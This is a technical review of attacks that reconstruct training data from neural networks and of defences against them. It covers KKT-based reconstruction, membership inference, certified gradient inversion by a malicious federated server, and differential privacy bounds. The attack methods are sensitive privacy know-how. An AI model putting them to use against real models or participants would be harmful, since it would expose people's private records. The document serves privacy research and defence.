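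In a second experiment, using the CIFAR10 network of Haim and colleagues, Refael and colleagues added a constant to every pixel of the training images. They then ran the attack without giving it information about the shift or penalising any pixel values. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions kept vague features of a few training images. With a shift of 5, they failed completely and looked like averages of several images, as expected from merging.

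The CIFAR10 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Refael and colleagues didn't retrain the network. They changed the first layer's biases so that the network's outputs on shifted images matched its earlier outputs on the originals. But the stationarity equation depends on the pixel values. If a neuron had weights w and bias b before the change, the shifted images, weighted by the same multipliers, add up to w + bu instead of w, where u is the shift. A shift of 5 in all 3,072 pixels has a length of 277, so even a small bias causes a large mismatch. The true images no longer solve the equations, and the attack might have failed for that reason as well as for lack of prior knowledge. The experiment on the sphere doesn't have this problem.

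### Does longer training expose more or less?

Haim and colleagues report that longer training improves reconstructions, and Refael and colleagues conclude the opposite, but the two groups studied different things:

| | Haim and colleagues | Refael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Training steps | How closely the weights satisfy the equations |
| Kind of evidence | Attacks on trained networks | Proof |
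| What they measure | Similarity of the best reconstructions to training images | Distance at which false solutions must exist |
| Attacker's prior knowledge | Pixel range and a tuned starting scale | None |

Both can be right. Longer training brings the true images closer to solving the equations, which should help a search that starts near them, but it also lowers ε, which lets equally good false solutions lie further from the true images.

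Neither claim has strong experimental support. The formula gives a minimum distance for false solutions, so a larger value for well-trained networks doesn't prove that less-trained networks are easier to attack. Refael and colleagues didn't compare networks trained for different lengths of time. Haim and colleagues did, and the reconstructions from their CIFAR10 network were of very similar quality after 10,000 steps and after a million, although the training loss was about a thousand times higher at 10,000 steps (0.0039 compared with 0.000004). For an attacker who knows the pixel range, training time therefore seems to matter little over this span. It also made little difference when Maciazek and Allison attacked fine-tuned classifiers.

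### Why kernels don't allow the split

Enough queries to a model with a Gaussian kernel determine its training points uniquely. So do the weights of an infinitely wide network, under the conditions Loo and colleagues set out. Splitting a training point in two fails here because the kernel is curved everywhere. For example, a model with the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and one training point at 0 with multiplier 1 outputs 1 at 0. Replacing that point with −1 and 1, each with multiplier ½, lowers the output to 0.61, so the attacker can reject the split.

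A ReLU network, by contrast, is made of linear pieces, and an attacker can't detect a split that stays within one piece. Adding neurons makes the pieces smaller. For example, a neuron with output max(x, 0) gives 1 for the point 1 and also an average of 1 for an equal mixture of 0.5 and 1.5. A second neuron with output max(x − 1.2, 0) separates them, because it gives 0 for the point and an average of 0.15 for the mixture. As a network with random starting weights and biases becomes infinitely wide, some neuron switches on or off between any two inputs, so the attacker can detect any split.

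Width alone doesn't protect against false solutions. At an exact KKT point, all the incoming weights are sums of training images, so moving in a direction perpendicular to all those images doesn't turn any neuron on or off, however many neurons there are. In a very wide network trained in the usual way, the random starting weights cover those directions. Haim and colleagues made the first layer's starting weights tiny, which helps their attack in other ways but removes most of this protection against false solutions.

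### Where a guarantee is possible

*Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran, 2024) proves that some attacks on ReLU networks must succeed. Its results are compatible with those in the paper Smorodinsky and Safran wrote with Refael because the two rely on different assumptions.

One theorem shows when an attacker can use a network's output to tell whether a candidate is a real training point. It assumes that the network has one hidden layer and has reached a KKT point, and that the data are nearly perpendicular to each other. Then, with high probability, every training point is on the margin, while the output for a fresh point from the same source is much smaller. This is because the output for x is a weighted combination of the inner products between x and the training points. For example, if the training set is 20 random points on a sphere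 of radius 100 in 10,000 dimensions, a training point's inner product with itself is 10,000, whereas two different points typically have an inner product of about 100 in magnitude. Even if a fresh point's inner products with all 20 training points had the same sign, they would typically add up to only about 2,000.

The attacker needs only the network's outputs for this test. If they don't know the margin but have a short list of candidates that includes at least one training point, they can use the largest output on the list as the margin. The test also works in fewer dimensions than the theorem requires. In an experiment with 20 training points, for which the theorem would require more than about 400 dimensions, nearly all fresh points fell below the margin at 100 dimensions, and about 80% did at 20.

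This test separates training points from fresh ones, but it can't detect the false solutions in Refael and colleagues' work, which are constructed to lie on the margin. In the one-neuron example, the neuron gives the same output for (1, 5) as for the real training point.

The other theorem is about reconstruction, but only for inputs that are single numbers. Suppose a network with one neuron, this time with a bias, trains on the point 2 with label +1. At the KKT point its output is max(0.4x + 0.2, 0), which equals the margin of 1 only at x = 2. Splitting the point into 1 and 3 would still satisfy stationarity, but the network's outputs there are 0.6 and 1.4, so an attacker who knows the margin can reject them. A single-number input has no direction perpendicular to the weight, so the point can't be split without changing the outputs.

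With more neurons, the output is a line with many kinks. The attacker lists the places where the output reaches the margin, or certain kinks where it runs flat along the margin. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that at least a quarter of these candidates are training points, whatever the size of the network or the training set. The proof requires that the attacker knows the margin, that at least one neuron is active for every training point, and that the weights are a local optimum of the maximum-margin problem, which is a stronger condition than the KKT conditions. If the network is only close to such an optimum, each candidate becomes a short interval, provided that the slopes aren't too close to zero. The attacker can't tell from the theorem which candidates are real, and no comparable result exists for images.

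### How much does prior knowledge restore?

A pixel range stops false images from lying arbitrarily far away, but it doesn't make the solution unique. If every pixel in an image is strictly inside the range, the image can still move a little in each of the 2,572 unused directions. How far it can move depends on the pixels nearest the limits.

Handwritten digits show how much the exact range matters. Border pixels are black in every image, so the weights contain no information about them. If the attacker knows that values run from 0 (black) to 1, a split can't change these pixels, because one of the two copies would become darker than black. Haim and colleagues subtracted the mean from their images and allowed values from −1 to 1. Black then lies inside the permitted range, so the penalty barely constrains the border pixels.

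A merged image always passes a range check, because the average of two permitted images is also permitted. If both originals are on the margin, the merged image is too. An attacker can reject it only by noticing that it looks like a double exposure, which requires some knowledge of what natural images look like.

The attacker can get part of the missing knowledge from the weights by searching only within the subspace that the first-layer weights reveal, as Tansley and colleagues do in a related attack. In the one-neuron example, this subspace is the horizontal axis, which excludes (1, 5) and (1, −5). Checking the margin then excludes every other split. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might infer information about the data from the model this way, and Smorodinsky and colleagues object that the uniqueness results are therefore not a defence.

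The attack does not always need an explicit pixel range. Habani and colleagues did not penalize pixel values outside a set range, and still got good reconstructions from networks trained with Muon. The scale at which the search starts may therefore matter more than the penalty, though nobody has carefully separated the two effects.

### Realistic images that were never in the training set

An attacker who knows what natural images look like might start from real photographs instead of noise. Runkel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10 classifiers with zero or one hidden layers. Their attack looks for images that would lead training to the observed weights. The table shows the squared distance between the weights it reached and the observed weights.

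| Starting images | What the attack returned | Distance, no hidden layer | Distance, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Noise | 0.0011 | 0.00006 |
| The training images | The training images, or close to them | 0.0014 | 0.0017 |
| Other CIFAR10 images | Those other images | 0.0030 | 0.0064 |

The attack mostly returned the images it started with. For the network with a hidden layer, noise fitted the weights about 28 times better than images initialized from the true training set, so an attacker who chose the images with the lowest loss would have kept the noise.

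The attack of Buzaglo and colleagues behaved similarly on a larger network. When it started from other CIFAR10 photographs, most of its outputs looked like those photographs, although one real training image appeared. Runkel and colleagues also used mixtures of training images and other photographs as starting images. When training images made up less than half of the mixture, the results ended up closer to the other photographs.

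Runkel and colleagues examined five natural-looking pictures that the same attack produced when it started from noise at a tuned scale. Four ranked among the ten closest matches to training images. The fifth ranked 51st and clearly didn't match its nearest training image, but it looked as convincing as some of the others.

Runkel and colleagues argue that this uncertainty preserves some privacy. It lets a person deny that a particular picture came from the training set, but an attacker who knows that about four in five pictures are real has still learned a great deal. The attacker could estimate this proportion by running the same attack on models trained on other images and counting the false matches, as Maciazek and Allison do for fine-tuned classifiers. Differential privacy can keep the proportion low. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) proves an upper limit on the probability that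 a possible record was in the training set of a model trained this way, even if a reconstruction is close to that record.

### Testing a list of suspects

An attacker who has a pool of real photographs can try to identify which of them the developer used to train the model. *ImpMIA* does this with the same equations as the reconstruction attack, but keeps the images fixed and solves only for the multipliers. A large multiplier suggests that the image was in the training set.

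Taking the images from a fixed pool and solving only for the multipliers removes most of the ambiguity, because the false images produced by splitting and merging are normally not in the pool. The equations are also linear in the multipliers, so at most one set of multipliers can reproduce the weights exactly if the pool has fewer images than the network has weights and no image's gradient is a weighted sum of the others. For the one-neuron network, a pool containing (1, 0) and (2, 1) gives multipliers of 1 and 0, which correctly identifies (1, 0) as the training image.

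The method discards images that the network misclassifies and adds a mirrored copy of each remaining image, since developers often train on mirrored images. It outperformed earlier membership inference attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a related dataset, CINIC-10, when the attacker knew nothing about how the developer had trained the model. It worked best when the pool included the whole training set, but was still competitive when the pool held only 10% of it. An image with a low score may still be a training image, because training images far from the margin should have multipliers near zero.

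This method can't check the output of a reconstruction attack, so the pool has to come from a source other than the attack. The attack selects pictures that satisfy the equations, and testing them against the same equations adds no evidence. For example, a pool containing only (1, 5) and (1, −5) gives each a multiplier of ½, although neither is real.

### An attack that can certify its results

Checking is even harder for tables of personal data, where a false record may look as plausible as a real one. Vero and colleagues repeat an attack ten to thirty times and trust the entries on which the runs agree. But agreement is weak evidence, since repeated runs of model inversion also tend to agree on pictures that are not training images.

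Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, describe a gradient inversion attack that proves which of its results are correct. The attacker is the central server in federated learning, and it sends participants a model with weights it has altered for the purpose. Participants train on these weights without checking them. The attack then works in rounds:

1. The server gives all first-layer neurons the same incoming weights w but different biases. Each neuron is then active only for records whose value ⟨w, x⟩ is above a certain threshold, so the thresholds divide the records into parallel slices.
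2. The participant computes a gradient on all its records and returns it. By subtracting the rescaled gradients of two neighbouring neurons, the server gets Σ βᵢxᵢ, summed over the records in the slice between their thresholds. The gradients for the biases give Σ βᵢ.
3. If a slice contains only one record, dividing the first sum by the second returns that record exactly.
4. For slices that may contain more, the server divides them further and repeats the process with new random weights in the last layer.

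The certificate is possible because the new weights change the numbers βᵢ but not the records. Suppose a slice contains the records (1, 0) and (0, 1), with β values of 2 and 3 in one round and 1 and 4 in the next. The weighted sums are then (2, 3) and (1, 4). If the slice contained only one record, both sums would be multiples of it. They are not multiples of each other, so the slice must contain more than one record. The full test applies the same idea to several smaller slices at once. If the records in the slice are linearly independent, the test gives the right answer with probability 1, apart from occasional errors caused by limited numerical precision.

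Diana and colleagues tested the attack on 2,048 records from the American Community Survey's income data. It recovered all of them within 11 rounds, certified them by round 12 and returned no false ones. An earlier attack without certificates needed 20 rounds, even when the researchers gave it the smallest gap between the records' values of ⟨w, x⟩, which a real attacker wouldn't know. After four rounds, the earlier attack had found nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and couldn't tell them apart. On housing data, with a poor guess at the gap, it never found more than 1,000 correct records and returned about 420 false ones.

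The certificate works because the server gets information about the same records using several sets of weights that it chose. Someone who downloads a finished model has only the one set of weights the developer published, so they can't run this check.

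## Which defences limit reconstruction, and at what cost?

*Differential privacy* limits every possible attack, including those not yet invented, so it gives stronger evidence of safety than the failure of any particular attack. The developer adds random noise during training, which usually makes the model less accurate.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

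Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

An outcome is whatever the developer releases, such as the final parameters. When ε is small, each outcome is almost equally likely with or without any one record, so it reveals little about that record. A single record can make an outcome at most 1.11 times as likely at ε = 0.1, and at most 148 times as likely at ε = 5. The second number, δ, allows for rare exceptions, and developers usually keep it below one divided by the number of records. If δ is zero, the guarantee is called *pure*.

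The definition covers one record at a time. If a person appears in five photographs, applying the pure inequality five times gives a factor of e^(5ε) for all five together, which is a much weaker guarantee.

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is *DP-SGD*. Each training step works as follows:

1. Select each training example independently with probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each selected example.
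3. Shorten any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
4. Add up the gradients, then add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by the expected number of selected examples and update the parameters as in ordinary SGD.

With C = 1, for example, step 3 shortens the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8). If σ = 2, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 2, which is more than the training example can contribute. Over T steps, ε is roughly proportional to q√(T log(1/δ))/σ, so longer training requires more noise for the same guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the noisy gradients from every step.

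### From ε to the chance of reconstruction

Suppose an informed adversary, who knows every record but one, has narrowed the missing record down to N equally likely candidates. Let D₋ be the known records. If the missing record is z, pure differential privacy gives

Pr[guess = z, training on D₋ and z] ≤ e^ε · Pr[guess = z, training on D₋ alone].

We now average both sides over the N candidates. The attacker makes only one guess, so the N probabilities on the right add up to at most 1 and average at most 1/N. The chance of naming the missing record is therefore at most e^ε/N.

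For ε = 5 and a million candidates, the bound on the attacker's probability of success is 148/1,000,000, or about 0.015%. For ten candidates it is 14.8, which gives no protection because no probability exceeds 1. Applying the definition of differential privacy to the attacker's failures instead shows only that, with ten candidates, the attacker must fail at least 0.6% of the time.

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* extends this argument to approximate reconstructions and to candidates that are not equally likely. A training procedure is (η, γ)-*reconstruction robust* if every attack has at most probability γ of reconstructing a record with error at most η, whatever the known records are. Let κ be the highest probability of achieving that error without seeing the model. Pure differential privacy then gives γ = κe^ε, which equals e^ε/N when the attacker has to identify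 the exact record among N equally likely candidates.

### An ε that stops reconstruction but not membership inference

Bounds based only on ε ignore the shape of the noise in DP-SGD. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, use that shape directly. Their bound is simplest when every step uses the whole training set. After the attacker subtracts the known gradients, each step leaves a signal of length at most C under noise of size σC. Over T steps, the signal amounts to at most √T/σ standard deviations of the noise, and the bound is

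γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

When √T/σ = 2, ε is about 10 at δ = 0.00001. If a record is equally likely to be in or out of the training set, the best membership test is then right at most 84% of the time. The table gives the limits on reconstruction. Ten thousand candidates could be the possible numbers on a four-digit licence plate in a photograph, an example from Hayes and colleagues.

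| Candidates | Using only ε and δ | 2022 bound | 2023 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 76% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

This amount of noise gives weak protection against membership inference and doesn't protect a record that the attacker has narrowed to ten candidates. But an attacker who starts with a million candidates has at most a 0.3% chance of naming the right one.

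Accepting this weaker protection can preserve a lot of accuracy. When Hayes and colleagues trained a new last layer for CIFAR10 on top of a public network, accuracy was 61.9% at ε = 1, 89.1% at ε = 10 and 93.9% without differential privacy.

They also built an attack to test how tight the bound is. For each candidate record, the attacker computes the clipped gradient at every step, takes its inner product with what remains of the noisy gradient, and sums the results. The true record should have the highest total because its gradient is part of what remains. With ten candidates, the attack succeeded almost as often as the bound allows.

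This attacker sees every training step. The reconstructor-network attack, which uses only the final parameters, failed at every reasonable privacy setting. An attack that uses every gradient but no list of candidates did better, but only when the noise was very weak. It began to work well at an ε between 100 and 1,000 for MNIST and between 1,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR10. The bounds give no useful guarantee at such values of ε, so a developer who chooses one of these values is assuming that no much better attack exists.

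Two models with the same ε can also have different reconstruction risks. Hayes and colleagues varied the sampling rate over 100 training steps, adjusting the noise to keep ε at 4, and gave the attack ten candidates to choose from. When each step used about 1% of the data, the upper bound on the attack's success rate was 20%, and it succeeded about 15% of the time. When each step used 99%, these figures rose to 35% and 32%. A developer worried about reconstruction should therefore calculate the bound for the planned training run instead of choosing ε by convention.

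### Newer bounds

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, extend this approach to other private releases, such as published statistics. Let f(α) be the lowest share of members that a membership test can miss when it wrongly flags a share α of non-members. They proved that an attack with blind-guess probability κ succeeds with probability at most

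1 − f(κ).

In the example with ten candidates, 76% is therefore also the highest share of members that a membership test can detect while wrongly flagging 10% of non-members. The same formula limits the chance that an attacker infers one attribute of a person or finds a description that singles out the missing record.

The more precise bound lets developers use about 20% less noise for the same calculated risk. In a test with GPT-2 fine-tuned to classify sentiment, using less noise raised accuracy from 52% to 70%. Kulynych and colleagues also analysed the state-level data from the 2020 US Census, which has ε = 10.6. By a standard calculation, the release could raise an attacker's chance of inferring an attribute by more than 99 percentage points, while their calculation limits the increase to 52.

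These bounds all depend on a chosen threshold for counting a reconstruction as successful. A partly correct reconstruction of a face can also do harm, so Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, bound the average error instead. They first calculate the most information, in bits, that training can reveal about one record. With full-batch training this is T/(2σ² ln 2), which is 2.9 bits when √T/σ = 2. Inferring membership takes one bit, while picking one record out of a million takes about 20, which helps explain why the same noise can stop reconstruction but not membership inference.

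They then use rate–distortion theory, which gives the lowest possible error for a given number of bits. For a single number drawn from a normal distribution, each revealed bit can at best halve the typical error. For images, they estimate from sample data how unpredictable the pixels are, dividing each image into small blocks to keep the calculation manageable. A developer can do this before training because it requires only the sampling rates, the noise levels and a sample of similar data.

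On CelebA at ε = 16, the attacker's pixel error is at least 51% of the error from always guessing the average image. The classifier was still 96.1% accurate, one percentage point below the version trained without differential privacy. At ε = 8, this lower bound was between 68% and 75% on four image datasets. These results support using an ε above 10 when membership isn't secret, but they don't show that every face is safe. The bound is an average over people, and an attacker may reconstruct unusual faces more accurately. Even a reconstruction with half the error of guessing the average face might be recognisable.

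### Why small datasets pay the most

Maciazek and Allison measured how much accuracy classifiers fine-tuned on 10 or 40 images lost when DP-SGD was strong enough to stop their attack. They considered the attack stopped when it succeeded at most 1.5% of the time at a 1% false-positive rate. The loss was large, even though their attacker should be easier to stop than an informed adversary.

| Private images | Number | Largest ε that stopped the attack | Accuracy lost |
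|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 7.2 | Over 30 points |
| MNIST | 40 | 6.0 | Just over 10 points |
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 15.5 | Over 30 points |
| CIFAR10 | 40 | 41.8 | Just over 10 points |

The noise lowers accuracy so much because it doesn't shrink with the dataset. If a last layer has 12,800 weights and is trained with C = 1 and σ = 1 on all its images at every step, the noise is a list of 12,800 random numbers with a length of about √12,800 ≈ 113. The gradients of ten images add up to a length of at most 10, so the noise is at least 11 times longer than the signal. With 50,000 images, the signal can be over 400 times longer than the noise.

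Maciazek and Allison chose their training settings to limit the damage, including batches that contained nearly the whole dataset. They also set δ to N^(−1.1), a common rule that gives 0.08 for ten images and 0.017 for forty. Hayes and colleagues used a far smaller δ, 0.00001, in their CIFAR10 experiments, so the two sets of ε values aren't comparable. The formal guarantee is weak when δ is as large as Maciazek and Allison's, and the table shows only what stopped this particular attack.

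This result is compatible with Balle and colleagues' finding that differential privacy can stop an informed adversary with very little loss of accuracy, because their training sets were much larger. A hospital with forty scans of a rare disease would lose more accuracy for the same protection.

### Defences against an attacker who sees gradients

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses*, compare defences for federated learning, where the attacker sees gradients instead of a finished model. They argue that differential privacy can be stricter than necessary. For example, if a participant reveals only the sum of two images, the release isn't differentially private, but an attacker without prior knowledge can't separate the images. This argument depends on what the attacker knows, because an attacker who already has one image could subtract it from the sum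 and recover the other exactly.

The table gives upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction error for networks with one hidden layer and random weights. The upper bound is the worst-case error of a known attack, and no attack can have a worst-case error below the lower bound. B is the number of images in the batch, and s = √(d/m) for images with d values and a hidden layer of m neurons. The lower bounds assume that the gradient contains noise of size σ, while σ₀ is the size of the noise added as a defence. r is the factor by which clipping shortens the gradient, or 1 if it doesn't. The formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors.

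| Defence | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bs | σs |
| Sending the sum of two training steps | Bs | σs |
| Adding noise | (B + σ₀)s | σs |
| Clipping the gradient | Bs | σrs |
| Clipping and noise (DP-SGD) | (B + σ₀r)s | σrs |
| Dropping a share p of the neurons | Bs/√(1 − p) | σs/√(1 − p) |
| Pruning the smallest gradient entries | Unknown | σs/√(1 − p̂) |

For pruning, p̂ depends on how much the pruned entries reveal about the images.

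Clipping alone doesn't hinder the known attack, because it rescales the gradient without changing its direction. Dropping three quarters of the neurons doubles the error bound, since it has the same effect as making the network a quarter as wide. The proof for the known attack doesn't work with pruning, so pruning might be a stronger defence, but nobody has proved that it is.

Liu and colleagues then attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10. They ran four different attacks against each defence and kept the lowest error, so that a defence wouldn't look good just because one attack worked poorly against it. They used the final training loss to measure how much each defence harmed the model. The table shows some of the results for batches of four images.

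| Defence | Lowest reconstruction error | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping to length 2 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Dropping 90% of gradient entries at random | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.76 |
| Pruning the smallest 90% of entries | 0.27 | 0.51 |

Pruning gave the highest reconstruction error for a similar loss of utility. The stronger noise damaged training far more and still protected the images less. But this ranking covers only four attacks, and an attack designed for pruned gradients might change it. Differential privacy is less efficient here, but its guarantee doesn't depend on the attack. The ranking is also weak evidence about attackers who download a finished model, since they never see individual gradients.

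### Do simpler measures help?

Hiding a model's parameters blocks every attack that reads them. This helps protect neural network classifiers, where reconstruction from queries has worked much less well. It doesn't protect image generators or kernel methods, which Barzilai and colleagues attacked using only the outputs.

Withholding a network's starting weights stops attacks that need them. Loo and colleagues say their own attack is useless against a network trained from scratch if the attacker doesn't have those weights. Withholding them doesn't help a developer who fine-tunes a public model, because the starting weights are already public, and it doesn't stop attacks that use only the final weights.

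Query limits offer little protection if they are as high as those of commercial image services. Rounding the answers may help more, but an attacker can partly compensate by collecting more of them, because rounding errors tend to average out. Returning only the predicted class would block the kernel attack in its present form, but would make the service less useful to customers who need confidence scores.

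Training on more data usually reduces the share of images an attacker can recover. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* recommends this, along with using smaller or linear models and training without weight decay. It warns that smaller models and omitting weight decay may reduce accuracy on new data, and that future attacks may overcome all these measures. Linear models are also risky against an informed adversary, and a larger dataset does not guarantee protection for people with unusual records.

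### Training on distilled images

Loo and colleagues suggest dataset distillation as a defence against their own attack. If the developer trains the public model only on the synthetic images produced by distillation, a successful attack should recover those instead of the private ones. This works only if the synthetic images are safe to reveal, and they may not be, because they occasionally copied training images in the experiments.

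Early evidence on whether dataset distillation protects privacy was mixed. *A Survey on Dataset Distillation* (2023) cites two studies in which models trained on synthetic data resisted membership inference. It also describes a version of the distillation method KIP that fixes part of each synthetic image at random values to make the real images harder to infer. However, *A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation* (2023) reported successful membership inference attacks on distilled data.

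Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, attacked newer distillation methods, which choose synthetic images so that training on them changes a network's weights in much the same way as training on the real data. The attacker has the synthetic images and a public dataset similar to the private one. The attack has three stages:

1. Train a model on the synthetic images and record how its loss falls. A classifier uses this curve to identify the distillation method and the network the developer used. It was right more than 75% of the time in most tests, with 20 combinations to choose from.
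2. Train a local copy of that network on the synthetic images, and use the outputs of all its layers to predict whether a given image was in the private dataset.
3. Train an image generator on the public data, with the local copy guiding it towards the private data.

On CIFAR10, synthetic datasets that trained better models also leaked more. The table compares two of them:

| | Distillation with MTT | Distillation with SelMatch |
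|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Accuracy of a model trained on them | 54.6% | 83.2% |
| Members detected, at 0.1% false positives | 3.2% | 74.8% |
| Generated images that count as recovered | 77% | 95% |

The last row isn't evidence of reconstruction. Chen and colleagues count an image as recovered if a classifier trained on the real data assigns it to the intended class, and a new picture of a cat can pass that test. Ho and colleagues found that a similar measure counts many faces of the wrong person as successes.

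The membership results are more worrying but also uncertain. Chen and colleagues trained the membership test by labelling as members the 20% of CIFAR10 training images they had left out of the distillation. The test may have learned partly to recognise images from the CIFAR10 collection, which would inflate its apparent success. The larger synthetic set also had a quarter as many images as the private one, whereas Loo and colleagues reduced 500 images to 20. The attack casts doubt on distillation as a defence but does not show that a very small synthetic set reveals individual images.

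Chen and colleagues suggest adding differential privacy to the distillation, which they expect to make the synthetic images less useful. Methods that do this have existed since 2022. Unlike ordinary distillation, they give every model trained only on the synthetic images at least the same privacy guarantee as the images themselves, because further processing can't weaken it. The bounds on reconstruction therefore apply to both the images and those models.
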